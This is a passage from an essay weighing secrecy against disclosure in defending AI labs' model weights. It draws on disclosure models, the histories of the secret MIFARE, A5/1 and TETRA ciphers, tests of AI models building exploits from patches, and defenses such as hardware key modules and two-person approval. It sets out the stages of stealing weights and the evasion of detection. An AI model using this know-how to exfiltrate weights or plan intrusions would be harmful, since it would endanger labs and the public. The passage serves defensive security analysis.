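He explains that many computer systems have to withstand repeated attacks. The American military was reporting more than 10,000 attacks on its computers every month. He also imagines a program with twelve possible ways in, eleven of which freeze it permanently. An attacker with one copy has a one in twelve chance of choosing the safe way, but one with a dozen copies is certain to find it and can then post it online.

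Swire's finished article appeared in 2004. As Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarizes it, he asks how much disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. The answers give four cases:

| | Disclosure helps defenders a lot | Disclosure helps defenders little |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure helps attackers a lot** | Information sharing | Military |
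| **Disclosure helps attackers little** | Open source | Public domain |

Secrecy suits the military case, because an army can identify its own people and order them to improve a defense, so it has little need to tell anyone else. Disclosure suits a system with many outside users, where nobody can reach only the friendly ones or order them all to fix a problem. By this test an AI lab's own network resembles the military case, because the lab knows who its employees are and can tell them what to do. The operating systems, networking equipment and chips underneath it have thousands of other owners, so they are closer to the open-source case. In a later article, described in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, Swire treats the effects of disclosure on security and on competition as largely independent.

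Stealing weights takes several steps, and they aren't all the same kind of attack. The first step, getting in, can be tried repeatedly. Someone who sends fake login pages to a lab's employees can fail a hundred times, lose almost nothing, and keep whatever they learn. A hidden design probably won't help the lab much at this step.

Once inside, the intruder has to find the weights without attracting attention. Each wrong guess might trigger an alarm, and the lab could then throw the intruder out and change whatever they had seen. This risk makes secrecy more useful, but only if the lab notices the intrusion. An advanced intruder who stays hidden for years can learn the layout almost as well as the staff know it, and a disloyal employee doesn't have to probe at all.

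Of the steps in stealing a model's weights, copying out terabytes of data comes closest to a first attack. It is conspicuous, and a thief caught halfway may never get another try. This is also the step where the lab most needs to stop the first attempt, because it can't get stolen weights back.

Swire defended this kind of case in an exchange on a security mailing list. Dave Aitel, of the security firm Immunity, had objected that an attacker can run any program as often as necessary. Swire replied that this isn't so when the program runs on somebody else's system and the attacker doesn't have continuous access (quoted in Aitel, 2004, *Re: Security & Obscurity*). The software that watches a lab's outgoing traffic fits that description until the attacker gets hold of the software or a detailed plan. They can then build a copy and practise on it many times before the real attempt.

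Attackers' ability to share what they learn also matters. A foreign intelligence service won't post its findings on a hacker forum, but its own teams can use them for years against several labs. If the labs buy the same product or copy the same layout, what the service learns at one will help it at the others. Swire calls this low "uniqueness". The service also has no reason to report a flaw to anyone who might fix it, so its secrecy deprives the defenders of information.

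*Swire on Disclosure* (2004), a post on the Shostack + Friends blog, praised Swire's article and called his model "semi-mathematical" because it rates each factor as high or low instead of giving it a number. An AI lab would find it hard to rate one of those factors, how much attackers learn from each attack, because it may detect only the attackers who make mistakes.

Swire also describes two kinds of hiding that remain effective longer. A defender can keep digging new pits and filling in old ones, so that each attacker faces something unfamiliar. A hidden camera, unlike a pit, can catch one trespasser after another without revealing where it is.

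### Who bothers to look

Anderson and Swire mostly take the people looking at a system as given. Park and Park, writing in October 2026, instead ask who will choose to look when looking takes effort. In their model, good-faith researchers report the flaws they find so that the owner can fix them, and malicious hackers exploit or sell them. Whoever first finds a flaw in a system "wins" that system. They call a system more secure if good-faith researchers are more likely to win it and malicious hackers less likely.

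A searcher's chance of winning depends on skill. If $n$ people search the same system and searcher $i$ has skill $s_i$, that searcher wins with probability

$$p_i = \frac{w(s_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(s_j)},$$

where $w$ is a weight that rises with skill. Someone with weight 2 competing against two people with weight 1 wins half the time. Park and Park give both kinds of searcher the same spread of skill, so that any difference in the results comes from their rewards. They assume that malicious hackers tend to gain more, because a serious flaw can sell for what one researcher called "life-changing money", while a good researcher can expect a modest bounty and some professional credit.

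In the model, searching a closed system has a cost $k$, and searching an open one has no cost. Openness here includes publishing documents, promising not to sue researchers, and paying them for what they report.

The simplest version has two searchers, one open system and one closed system. A searcher who values winning at $V$ goes to the closed system if

$$V\,(p_C - p_O) > k,$$

where $p_C$ and $p_O$ are the chances of winning the closed and the open system. Suppose that $k$ is 1, and that winning is worth 10 to a malicious hacker and 2 to a good researcher. (These numbers are hypothetical too.) The hacker will pay to search the closed system if it improves the odds by more than 10 percentage points, but the researcher needs an improvement of more than 50 points. Anywhere between the two, the hacker goes to the closed system and the researcher stays with the open one. Park and Park call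 this selection. Crowding pulls the other way, because each person who joins a search reduces everyone else's chance of winning and so makes the other system more attractive.

In this version, a closed system is more likely than an open one to fall to a malicious hacker, provided that someone finds a flaw in it and that winning is worth at least twice what it costs the hacker to look. If the cost is higher, it may deter everyone from looking. That exception does little to protect an AI lab, because a state that wants the lab's models will pay a great deal to look for flaws.

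The main result, Theorem 2, allows many searchers and many systems of different value. Each searcher also has a personal level of motivation $z$, and malicious hackers tend to have higher levels. Park and Park look for equilibria, in which nobody could do better by changing plans alone. If $\beta$ is the fraction of all searchers who are malicious, they prove that:

- In every equilibrium where somebody searches a closed system, malicious hackers win more than a fraction $\beta$ of the total value won across closed systems, and less than $\beta$ across open ones.
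- If there are also enough searchers, every open system is more likely than every closed one to fall first to a good researcher, and every closed system is more likely than every open one to fall first to a malicious hacker.

The second part needs a further condition. Writing $h_G$ and $h_B$ for how motivation is distributed among good and malicious searchers, there must be some $\chi < 1$ such that

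$$\frac{h_G(z)}{h_B(z)} \le \chi$$

for all sufficiently high $z$. In words, a malicious hacker must be more likely than a good researcher to have any given very high level of motivation, by a margin that never shrinks to nothing. This seems reasonable if the largest rewards are criminal ones, and for AI weights they probably are.

Park and Park estimate how many searchers are enough when a fifth of them are malicious. If the hackers' average motivation is twice the researchers', they estimate between 6 and 28, depending on the cost of searching and how much skill matters. If the two averages are within about 5 percent of each other, the range is 15 to 4,303. These are deliberately cautious upper limits. ChatGPT produced the first approximations, and they checked them with a separate program.

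The size of the effect also varies. With an average motivation of 2 for hackers and 1.5 for researchers, the theorem's formulas imply that as the number of searchers grows, malicious hackers win the closed system about a third of the time and the open one just under a fifth. If the researchers' average is 1.9, the closed figure falls to about 22 percent, so the theorem sometimes favors openness by only a couple of percentage points. Losing the open system to malicious hackers almost one time in five would also be alarming if the prize were a set of frontier weights.

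The model covers events only until somebody finds a flaw, and it assumes that the owner will fix whatever a good researcher reports. Park and Park acknowledge that AI tools now find flaws faster than developers can repair them.

In Remark 5, Park and Park describe a weak point in their own argument, which assumes that examining an open system costs nothing. If it costs even a little, then as the number of potential searchers grows, each one's chance of being first shrinks until, for most people, it no longer justifies the cost. Only the most strongly motivated still take part, and malicious hackers are overrepresented among them. The selection effect that made closed systems worse now applies to open ones too, and in the limit both attract the same mix of searchers. Park and Park concede that this may invalidate their result when the number of potential searchers is very large, though they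 say that it doesn't have to.

They still expect open systems to do better in practice, because with realistic numbers a little more effort hardly changes who searches what. This is a judgment, not part of the theorem. They also point out that the result still holds if even a small fraction of good researchers find flaws without effort, for example by accident. This happens with web browsers, which people use every day, but nobody outside a lab uses its weight storage every day, and reading the plans for it carefully would take days of skilled work.

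### Can outsiders look at all?

An outsider who wants to test a lab's internal network has to connect to it, and doing that without permission is a crime in many countries. The law will mostly keep well-meaning researchers away, but it won't deter a foreign intelligence service. Park and Park assume that a given system costs the same to examine whatever the searcher's motives are, and say that other differences between well-meaning and malicious searchers could strengthen or weaken their results. A lab would create a difference that favors attackers if it published its network map but let nobody test the network. Attackers could use the map to plan a break-in, while well-meaning researchers could only look for mistakes visible on paper.

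The theorem fits much better for parts that outsiders can get a copy of. Anyone can run a published program, buy a security chip or study the specification of an encryption protocol without breaking into a lab. Secrecy also protects these parts least, because an attacker with a copy can practise on it indefinitely, as Aitel said. The case for publishing is therefore strongest for the standard components of a lab's defenses. It is weakest for facts about one installation, such as which server holds the weights, because few good researchers could do anything useful with them.

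A lab can also give selected outsiders the full plans and permission to attack, while withholding both from everyone else. In the earlier example, 9,000 hours of work by outsiders without the plans were worth only 900 hours with them. Adding 1,000 hours by invited testers with the plans would be worth more, and an attacker would then find flaws at a rate of $K/20{,}000$ while the design stayed secret. If the design leaked, the rate would rise to $K/2{,}000$, five times worse than if the lab had published it and attracted 9,000 hours of testing. But a lab that publishes its network design without letting outsiders attack the network is unlikely to attract anything like that much testing. Anderson's warning about evaluators on the vendor's payroll also applies to invited testers, so the lab should pick people who would be glad to find embarrassing flaws.

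## Do secret designs stay secret?

Whether a lab should hide a design depends on how likely the design is to become known to outsiders, which has to be estimated from past cases rather than proved. The best historical evidence comes from ciphers, because a cipher has a known maker and date of introduction, and researchers who break one usually publish the result.

### Three ciphers that came out

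MIFARE Classic is a contactless smart card used at ticket gates and office doors. The Austrian company Mikron launched it in 1994. Philips later bought Mikron, and Philips's chip division became NXP Semiconductors. The card's cipher, CRYPTO1, stayed secret for more than a decade. Garcia et al. (2008) cite company figures of about 200 million cards in use, some 85 percent of the contactless smart card market.

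Two teams recovered the design in different ways. Nohl, Evans and colleagues reconstructed it from the chip itself with a mostly automated method, which specialists had commonly thought too expensive. Garcia et al. recorded the exchanges between cards and readers and worked backwards from them. The cipher was also weak. Its key has only 48 bits, and according to Radboud University's *Security Flaw in Mifare Classic*, researchers there could compute all the keys from a single recorded exchange. They demonstrated this on the doors of their own building. NXP asked a court to forbid publication, and the judge ruled against the company on 18 July 2008.

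NXP's customers could have changed a leaked key, but replacing a weak cipher required new cards and often new readers, and many customers put that off. Eight years later, *Ciphertext-only Cryptanalysis on Hardened Mifare Classic Cards Extended* (Meijer, 2016) still described the Mifare Classic as the most widely deployed contactless smart card in the world.

The A5/1 cipher had far more users. European engineers designed it in the late 1980s to encrypt GSM calls between a phone and the nearest tower, and equipment makers received the design in confidence. An outline leaked in 1994, and in 1999 Marc Briceno and colleagues reconstructed the full design from an ordinary phone. The next year Alex Biryukov, Adi Shamir and David Wagner published an attack that could run on a personal computer after a large one-time computation. Networks kept using the cipher. In 2009 Karsten Nohl, who had helped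 to recover the MIFARE design, led a project to carry out that computation and publish the results, which made eavesdropping possible for skilled amateurs. By then billions of phones relied on GSM, and operators had to upgrade their networks to remove the flaw.

The ciphers in TETRA, a European radio standard from the 1990s, stayed secret longest. Police forces, emergency services and operators of critical infrastructure use TETRA. The standard was public, but only radio manufacturers and others who signed a strict non-disclosure agreement could see its four ciphers, according to Zero Day's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*. Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels reverse-engineered the ciphers at the Dutch firm Midnight Blue and published the first public in-depth analysis, *All cops are broadcasting* (2023). They found five flaws, two of them critical. Crypto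 Museum's *TETRA:BURST* (2023) reports that TETRA is used in the critical infrastructure of more than 100 countries.

One of the flaws looks deliberate. The cipher TEA1 shrinks its 80-bit key to 32 bits, which leaves about 4.3 billion possibilities, few enough for an ordinary computer to try them all. ETSI, the body that wrote the standard, rejected the word "backdoor" and cited the export controls of the time. The people who bought the radios had no means of discovering the shortened key, which a public reviewer would soon have noticed.

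ETSI published the ciphers later in 2023. In 2025, the same researchers reported on a separate, secret layer of encryption for TETRA's more sensitive users. This layer used a sound public cipher with a 128-bit key, but cut the key to 56 bits before using it. A lab can likewise choose the best public cipher and then weaken it with private software that nobody outside the lab has read.

The three ciphers stayed out of public view for roughly thirteen, twelve and more than twenty-five years, but others may have had the designs before somebody published them. In 2013 the Washington Post reported, from documents that Edward Snowden had leaked, that the National Security Agency could decode A5/1 traffic without the key. An AI lab might accept twelve years or more of secrecy, since its current weights will be obsolete long before then, but its most dangerous adversaries are the least likely to publish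 a design they obtain.

### The open competition and the ciphers nobody sees

AES, the cipher a lab would normally use to encrypt its weights, has the opposite history. In 1997 the American standards agency NIST invited cryptographers anywhere to propose a successor to its ageing standard, DES, and required them to publish their designs. NIST accepted fifteen entries, and rival teams attacked one another's work at open conferences. Cryptographers in the audience found a serious weakness in Deutsche Telekom's entry, MAGMA, the day it was presented. In 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and renamed it the Advanced Encryption Standard. Attackers have sometimes got around AES through careless implementations, but the best published attack on the full cipher with a 128-bit key is only about four times faster than trying every key, which is still far too slow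 to be practical.

MAGMA's designers had made a bad mistake, as CRYPTO1's had, but public review exposed it before it could do much harm. CRYPTO1 was already in 200 million cards when its flaws were found. Public review doesn't always find flaws quickly, though. In 2022 researchers broke SIKE, a candidate in a later NIST competition for ciphers that can resist quantum computers, in about an hour on a single processor core, after cryptographers had studied it publicly for years.

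Classified ciphers are a less clear case. The NSA protects some of the American government's most sensitive traffic with ciphers it has never published, and no break of one still in secret use is publicly known. The nearest thing to a test came in 1998, when the agency declassified Skipjack, a cipher it had designed for encrypted telephones. Academic cryptographers soon found an attack on 31 of its 32 rounds, the repeated scrambling steps, but not on the whole cipher. At least one secret design therefore survived exposure, though narrowly. Unlike a company selling transit cards, the NSA has many mathematicians to attack its own designs and tight control over the devices that contain them. Even so, in 2003 the American government approved AES, a public cipher, for top-secret information.

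Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these cases. A secret cipher is publicly known to be broken only if an outsider recovers it, finds a flaw and announces it. Outsiders can't count an unrecovered cipher as a success, because it may be merely unexamined, and they can't count a failure that a foreign intelligence service has found and kept quiet. Failures of public ciphers are recorded more completely because they make good academic papers. Companies with weak designs may also be more inclined to hide them, so secrecy and weakness could appear together even if secrecy doesn't cause weakness.

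The cases support the narrower conclusion that designs manufacturers put into millions of devices eventually became public, because anyone could buy a device and study it for as long as they liked. How far that applies to an AI lab depends on which of its secrets an outsider can get hold of.

### How secrets leave an AI lab

An AI lab doesn't hand out copies of its network map or alarm rules, so they are more like classified ciphers than transit cards. But the lab's staff know them, and some staff leave each year. If 500 people know how a lab has arranged its defenses, and a tenth of them leave and are replaced each year, then after five years about 250 people outside the lab know at least an older version of the design, including which team approves exceptions and which logs go unread.

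There is little public data on how much knowledge travels this way. In Situational Awareness, a 2024 work of advocacy, Aschenbrenner claimed that outsiders could pick up lab secrets at San Francisco parties or by looking through office windows, and that a Chinese lab could offer a researcher $100 million to change sides. He also cited the arrest of a Chinese national accused of taking AI code from Google, who already had access. Staff can also carry knowledge with them when they lawfully change employers, but those moves produce no arrests to count.

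Accidents are easier to document. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay arguing for tighter protection of models that labs use internally, lists three at Anthropic in the spring of 2026. In March a misconfigured content management system revealed information about Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model, before its planned announcement. Later that month Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant. In April an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic opened it to a small set of partners under Project Glasswing, a programme for finding flaws in important software.

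Secrecy protected something different in each case. Early news about Mythos Preview spoiled an announcement. The Claude Code leak exposed the source code of a program that customers install on their own computers, so anyone determined to study it already had a harder-to-read copy. The leak gave competitors a clearer view of Anthropic's engineering, and Anthropic could not recall the source code, just as NXP could not recall its cipher. But the leak didn't expose the model weights, and Anthropic continued to offer the program.

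The Mythos Preview incident is more worrying, and accounts of it differ in emphasis. Press reports in April said that the outsiders had guessed the model's location. *Closing the AI Security Gap* says they got in through access that Anthropic had given a third-party contractor, and it doesn't mention a guess. The difference matters because a location is part of the design, while a contractor's access works like a key. If a secret address was the main barrier, the model's security depended on obscurity. If the group also needed the contractor's access, Anthropic's mistake was in how it controlled a credential, and a better-hidden address would only have slowed the group down. The essay says the outsiders reached a running model but doesn't claim that they copied its weights. Anthropic could cut off their access to a running model, but it could not have recalled stolen weights.

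All three incidents came to light, so they have the same selection problem as the ciphers. A lab that hears about the reporter who found a draft announcement may never learn whether an intelligence officer read the same page a week earlier.

### What AI does to a closed design

Reverse-engineering a closed program used to take scarce experts weeks. The best evidence that this has changed comes from Anthropic, which tested how quickly its models could find a flaw by studying the update that fixes it. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to locate the fix, which reveals the flaw still present on machines without the update. Specialists call such flaws N-days, as opposed to zero-days, which the software's makers don't yet know about.

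Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, tried this with Firefox, whose source code is public, and with the core of Microsoft Windows, whose source code is not. They gave the models what an attacker would have on the day the fix appeared. For Windows, that meant the compiled versions from before and after the fix, Microsoft's short public advisory, and publicly available technical aids. They first checked whether a model could crash the vulnerable version by triggering the right flaw, and then whether it could turn the crash into a full exploit that took control of the machine or, for Firefox, escaped the limits on what a web page's code may do.

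| Mythos Preview's results | Firefox (public source) | Windows (secret source) |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws tested | 18 | 21 |
| Correct crashes | 14 | 18 |
| Time for all the crashes | About 3 hours | Within 6 hours |
| Full exploits | 8 | 8 |

The model produced 18 Windows crashes and eight full exploits. The crashes cost about $2,200 in computing charges, and the exploits cost a separate $15,700, or about $2,000 each. Retellings that credit the model with 18 working Windows exploits in six hours merge the two results. None of Anthropic's other models produced a full Windows exploit. Xiao and colleagues point out that an intruder with an exploit still has to find targets, deliver it and avoid detection.

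The hidden source code seems to have protected Windows very little. Mythos Preview triggered crashes with 86 percent of the flaws in the closed system and 78 percent of those in the open one, and it fully exploited 38 percent and 44 percent respectively. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the two experiments used different kinds of flaws and different definitions of success, and the researchers considered the Windows task substantially harder. Anthropic was also testing its own product. But a strong model can now get past in hours a barrier that once took experts weeks, and Microsoft typically needs seven days to offer an update to 90 percent of the machines on its managed service.

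Microsoft based its estimates on a slower pace of exploitation. It had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview triggered crashes with 13 of those 14.

These results cover software that an attacker can get a copy of. That includes much of the software around a lab's weights, such as firewalls, remote-access products and the closed firmware in its GPUs, but not the lab's network map, which nobody can download. An opinion article, Infosecurity Magazine's *Open Source is the Tip of the Iceberg*, argues that closed products now carry the larger hidden risk because fewer people have examined them. It cites Verizon's finding that attacks through flaws in network edge devices, many of them closed, had grown eightfold in a year. The figure dates from 2025, so attackers were already getting past that obscurity before Mythos Preview.

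People have done similar work on a smaller scale. *ИИ окончательно разрушает «безопасность через неясность»* ("AI is finally destroying security through obscurity"; Antipov, 2026), a Russian trade-press article, describes a laptop owner who used Claude Code to take apart the machine's start-up firmware and unlocked 55 hidden settings.

Venture in Security (2026), an industry newsletter, argues that obscurity used to work because nobody had time to find most weaknesses. An attacker could study a few organisations closely or try crude tricks on thousands, but AI agents make it easier to study thousands closely. This mainly hurts ordinary companies that attackers used to overlook. Major intelligence services were always going to notice an AI lab, but the lab may have forgotten servers that its intruders missed, and an agent that checks every machine will find those sooner.

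### Finding flaws is outrunning fixing them

The same tools can help defenders, provided someone repairs the flaws they find. If outside researchers can read a closed system as easily as an open one, the slowdown Anderson describes shrinks for both attackers and defenders, and hiding a design helps or hurts its owner less.

Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of the serious ones and confirmed 1,587, or about 91 percent. Maintainers couldn't keep up. By June 2026, according to Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*, they had fixed 97 of the 1,596 flaws Anthropic had reported to 281 projects, or about 6 percent. That share will have risen, since some of the unfixed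 flaws had only recently been reported, but volunteers maintain many of these projects and each report takes time to check.

AI might write the repairs too. *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), from the password-manager company 1Password, describes 6,480 attempts by two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to repair six recently disclosed flaws. The company discarded 400 attempts in which a model appeared to have looked up the real fix. Of the rest, 26 percent repaired the flaw cleanly, and another 20 percent repaired it but broke or altered something unrelated. The remaining 54 percent left the flaw in place, introduced a new one, or both. The share of clean repairs rose to only 31 percent with carefully checked guidance and fell to 15 percent with wrong guidance. The researchers had expected more than 67 percent.

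1Password chose flaws whose repair needed changes in several places, ran the models with default settings and spending limits, and didn't test Mythos Preview. It reports that critics thought those constraints held the models back, and success varied widely among the six flaws. The results therefore don't show that AI is better at attacking than repairing. Anthropic's tests also included Opus 4.8, which built full exploits for only two of the 18 Firefox flaws and none of the 21 Windows flaws.

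Attackers can check their work more easily than defenders can. An attacker can see whether an exploit works by running it, while a defender has to show that a repair closes every route to the flaw and breaks nothing else. If each attempt had an independent 26 percent chance of being clean, five attempts would produce at least one clean repair 78 percent of the time, for under $15, but the defender would still have to work out which one it was. Anthropic similarly told 1Password that models now generate patches faster than people can verify them.

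### The autumn of 2026

These pressures met in October 2026, which security specialists called "Black October". Several groups of researchers used AI to find a serious flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70 percent of the websites whose server software outsiders can identify. According to Sundararajan's *Black October*, people had suspected since 2004 that such an attack was possible, but nobody could make it work. PHP's code had been public throughout, so two decades of public scrutiny had not been enough to find the flaw.

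PHP's maintainers warned website owners that a fix was coming but kept the details secret. This kind of secrecy, called an embargo, doesn't conflict with Kerckhoffs's principle, since it only has to last until the fix is ready. According to Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?*, the details got out well before the fix was due, after someone accidentally released a video of the attack and others used AI to work out the rest. Governments had advised owners to take their sites offline, and several European government sites went offline. Cloudflare's chief executive told reporters that the company, which handles traffic for many websites, had detected millions of attempts to exploit the flaw.

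Embargoes were also already failing because several people now find the same flaw at about the same time. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports that the security analyst Himanshu Anand was the eleventh person in six weeks to report a flaw in an online shop. In another case, a researcher agreed a five-day embargo with the makers of Linux distributions, but others who had independently found the same class of flaw published it within hours. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that public clues about a repair may now be enough for an AI agent to build an exploit, and that open-source projects should issue fixes faster.

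The threat intelligence firm VulnCheck counted twice as many reported flaws as a year earlier, according to Reuters' *AI-discovered bugs may soon trigger fresh disruptions, cyber experts say*. Microsoft fixed a record 966 flaws in its September update, by Antipov's account. It then issued an update for more than 1,400, many of which Claude had apparently helped to find, according to Center for AI Safety's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”*. Microsoft's products were part of the surge even though their source code is closed, but the company's own engineers, who can read that code, may have found many of the flaws.

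A reported flaw does not always lead to a successful attack. The experts who spoke to Reuters agreed that defenders had less time but disagreed on what would follow. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the file-transfer tool curl, thought AI tends to find exotic flaws that criminals struggle to use. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, had argued before the surge that even an accidental public release of Mythos Preview's weights would have sped up existing trouble without causing a disaster. At the end of October he largely held to that view but admitted he was nervous about it.

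### Closing the source code

In the spring, after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but before the October surge, some organisations decided that openness was no longer worth the risk. On 15 April 2026 the scheduling company Cal.com announced that it would close its code after five years as an open-source business. In *Open source is collapsing under AI-powered threats* (2026), Cal.com's chief executive, Bailey Pumfleet, compared open code to "handing out the blueprint to a bank vault". The announcement also quotes the head of a security firm, who claimed that open-source applications are five to ten times easier to exploit than closed ones, but gives no data for this.

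England's National Health Service followed, according to Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* (2026), which quotes internal guidance requiring all source code to be private from 11 May unless an engineering board approved an exception. NHS England had previously published its code so that other organisations could build on it cheaply.

Critics mainly objected that closing the code came too late and wouldn't stop AI from finding flaws in it. The blog post *NHS goes to war against open source* (2026) points out that other people had already copied the NHS code and that AI companies had probably collected it. FOSS Force's *AI Pushes Cal.com to Shutter Open and Go Nonfree* (2026) calls Cal.com's decision security through obscurity and describes how a frontier model reconstructed a 1986 Apple II program from raw machine code and found a security hole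 in it.

That example is better evidence against hiding the code of programs that people install than against hiding Cal.com's. Cal.com runs its service on its own machines, so an outside attacker has no compiled copy to take apart. Closing the code therefore delays attackers somewhat, and the delay should grow as the private version diverges from the published one. The company weakened this protection a little by releasing Cal.diy, an open version for hobbyists, because any flaw the two versions share is still visible in public code.

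A company that closes its code loses outside help and has to buy equivalent scrutiny or go without it. Anthropic's scan covered open-source projects, and the researchers who found the PHP flaws reported them to PHP's maintainers. In Clubic's *L'IA tue-t-elle vraiment l'open source ?*, Jim Zemlin, head of the Linux Foundation, proposed instead giving open-source maintainers the same AI tools so that they can repair flaws before criminals use them. The backlog of repairs is an obstacle to his proposal. David Lindner, a security chief with 25 years in the field, says in the same article that finding flaws was never the difficulty and that his profession already has many it doesn't fix.

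Closing code does not shrink that backlog, though it may slow its growth by keeping honest reporters out. It makes most sense for software that only its owner runs and that few outsiders were examining. Much of an AI lab's internal software fits that description, and labs already keep it private. For software that others install or reuse, the evidence favours paying for repairs over hiding the code. The 1Password results suggest that some of the money should go to people who can check repairs, not only to models that write them.

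### Keeping security research out of the training data

Attackers' models can also learn from publications about security. In IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*, Patrick Fussell, who runs the company's simulated attacks on clients, writes that his profession has always shared its techniques freely. A newcomer used to need months of practice to turn a published technique into a working attack, and that delay gave defenders time to respond. Now a model trained on the publication may help an unskilled attacker use the technique. He expects the most advanced work to move into invitation-only groups where companies can't collect it for training.

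Fussell's evidence is experience and early signs, such as conference speakers who describe a technique but withhold the code. He doesn't measure how much a model gains from any given article. Anthropic's Windows test gives some reason to think this gain is limited. Xiao and colleagues used flaws from after the models' training data ended, so Mythos Preview could not have memorised write-ups of them, yet it crashed the system with 18 of them. It may well have learned the general craft from decades of public research, but that research is already in the training data and nobody can withdraw it. Withholding new work could matter more for a truly new technique, at least until someone else finds it independently. The eleven reports of one shop's flaw suggest that this may not take long.

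Fussell acknowledges that private sharing would make it harder for beginners to learn, and that security companies that build their detection tools from public research would have to negotiate access to it. In return, he expects techniques to stay effective for longer and trusted defenders to hear about threats earlier. Amateur attackers would lose the most, while a state intelligence service would lose much less because it employs its own researchers and can try to place one in the group.

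## Which AI lab defenses still work when the attacker knows them?

A state can plant an employee who will read the security manual, so a lab needs defenses that hold against someone who knows how they work. Six common defenses come close to meeting that standard: encryption with keys held in hardware, two-person approval for access to the weights, interfaces that never release the whole weights file, egress limits (caps on how fast data can leave), physical isolation, and confidential computing with remote attestation.

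Two public documents describe these defenses in some detail. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) covers what the company had in place by May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, the third tier of its safety policy. The security rules for that tier are meant to stop criminals, corporate spies and many insiders, but not state hackers who single out the company.

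*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) covers the attackers that Anthropic left out. The researchers wrote this first draft for a nonprofit task force that draws on security staff from the labs, government specialists and data centre operators. They assume an attacker with about 1,000 people, expertise years ahead of public research, years to work and up to $1 billion to spend.

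### Keys that never leave the hardware

An intruder who finds the key next to the encrypted weights can copy both. To prevent this, a lab can keep the key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that generates the key and never gives it out. An authorized machine sends a request to the module, which does the calculation internally and returns only the result. An attacker who knows the make of the module, the cipher and the file format still has about $10^{77}$ possible keys to try.

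The lab can therefore name the cipher it uses. It has more to gain from letting others read the software around the cipher, because a mistake like TETRA's shortened key would be in that software.

Encryption does not stop an intruder who takes over an account that is allowed to use the module, because the intruder can order the module to decrypt without ever seeing the key. Encryption also doesn't protect the weights while a chip runs the model. Thiergart and colleagues want chip makers to reduce this exposure. The chip would keep its keys in a component that the host, the ordinary computer the chip is attached to, can't read. The weights would arrive encrypted, and the chip would block the host's access to the relevant memory before decrypting them. It would encrypt any results before restoring that access.

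The factory would also burn an identity key into each chip so that the chip can prove to other machines that it is genuine. Nobody can change this key once it is burned in, which departs from Kerckhoffs's demand for a changeable key. If the key leaks, the lab can only stop trusting that chip, which costs far more than changing a password.

### Two people for every access

If a module decrypts for any authorized account, the lab must ensure that one stolen account isn't enough to get the weights. At Anthropic, an employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically.

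An attacker who knows this rule will try to compromise two people instead of one. How much harder that is depends on how many people can make and approve requests. Suppose, for illustration, that each of them independently has a 1 percent chance of being under the attacker's control.

| People with authority | Chance that at least one is compromised | Chance that at least two are |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.4% |
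| 100 | 63% | 26% |

Requiring a second person makes the attacker more than twenty times less likely to succeed when ten people have access, but cuts the chance of success by only a little more than half when a hundred do. The real figures would be worse against a state that recruits deliberately, but the comparison shows why a lab that adopts the rule should also keep the access list short.

The lab can enforce the rule through ordinary software, which an administrator might be able to edit, or through mathematics. In the simplest mathematical version, the lab splits the key $K$ into two shares. It picks a random string $K_1$ as long as $K$ and computes

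$$K_2 = K \oplus K_1,$$

where $\oplus$ compares two strings bit by bit and writes a 1 wherever they differ. One person holds $K_1$ and another holds $K_2$. Combining them in the same way gives back $K$. Someone with only one share has learned nothing, however well they understand the scheme, because every possible $K$ still fits what they hold. This is an example of Shannon's perfect secrecy.

Thiergart and colleagues accept either method. They require two people because private companies can't vet employees as thoroughly as governments can, and at least one of the two must belong to the most trusted of five staff tiers. Anthropic describes a software system for approvals. The company also requires extra reviews and cryptographic signatures for changes to the code behind its security infrastructure, which makes it harder for one employee to rewrite the rule.

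Publishing the two-person approval rule may even help. Some shops post a notice that staff can't open the safe, to discourage robbers from threatening them. Similarly, a blackmailer who knows that no single employee can release the weights has less reason to approach one. But the published rule is reassuring only if the lab follows it, and Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among its unfinished work. It also classed anyone who can request access to systems that process the weights as a "sophisticated" insider, and put the risk from such people outside the scope of ASL-3. Two-person approval makes it harder for these insiders to steal the weights, but in 2025 Anthropic did not claim that it would stop them.

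### Interfaces that never hand over the file

The strictest version of a copy-resistant interface accepts only a short list of requests, such as answering a question or training on a given set of data, and none of them returns the weight file. An attacker who obtains the list learns which requests exist but still has no request that returns the file.

Thiergart and colleagues build their whole network around this idea. They put every system that needs direct access to the weights into a "Weight Enclave", a separate network that runs only code the lab has tested and signed. Nobody may write and run code interactively inside it. Researchers elsewhere in the lab send it requests and receive results. Experiments written by AI models run outside the enclave, in a confined environment with few privileges. The secrets are staff credentials and the key that signs approved code, and the lab can replace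 both.

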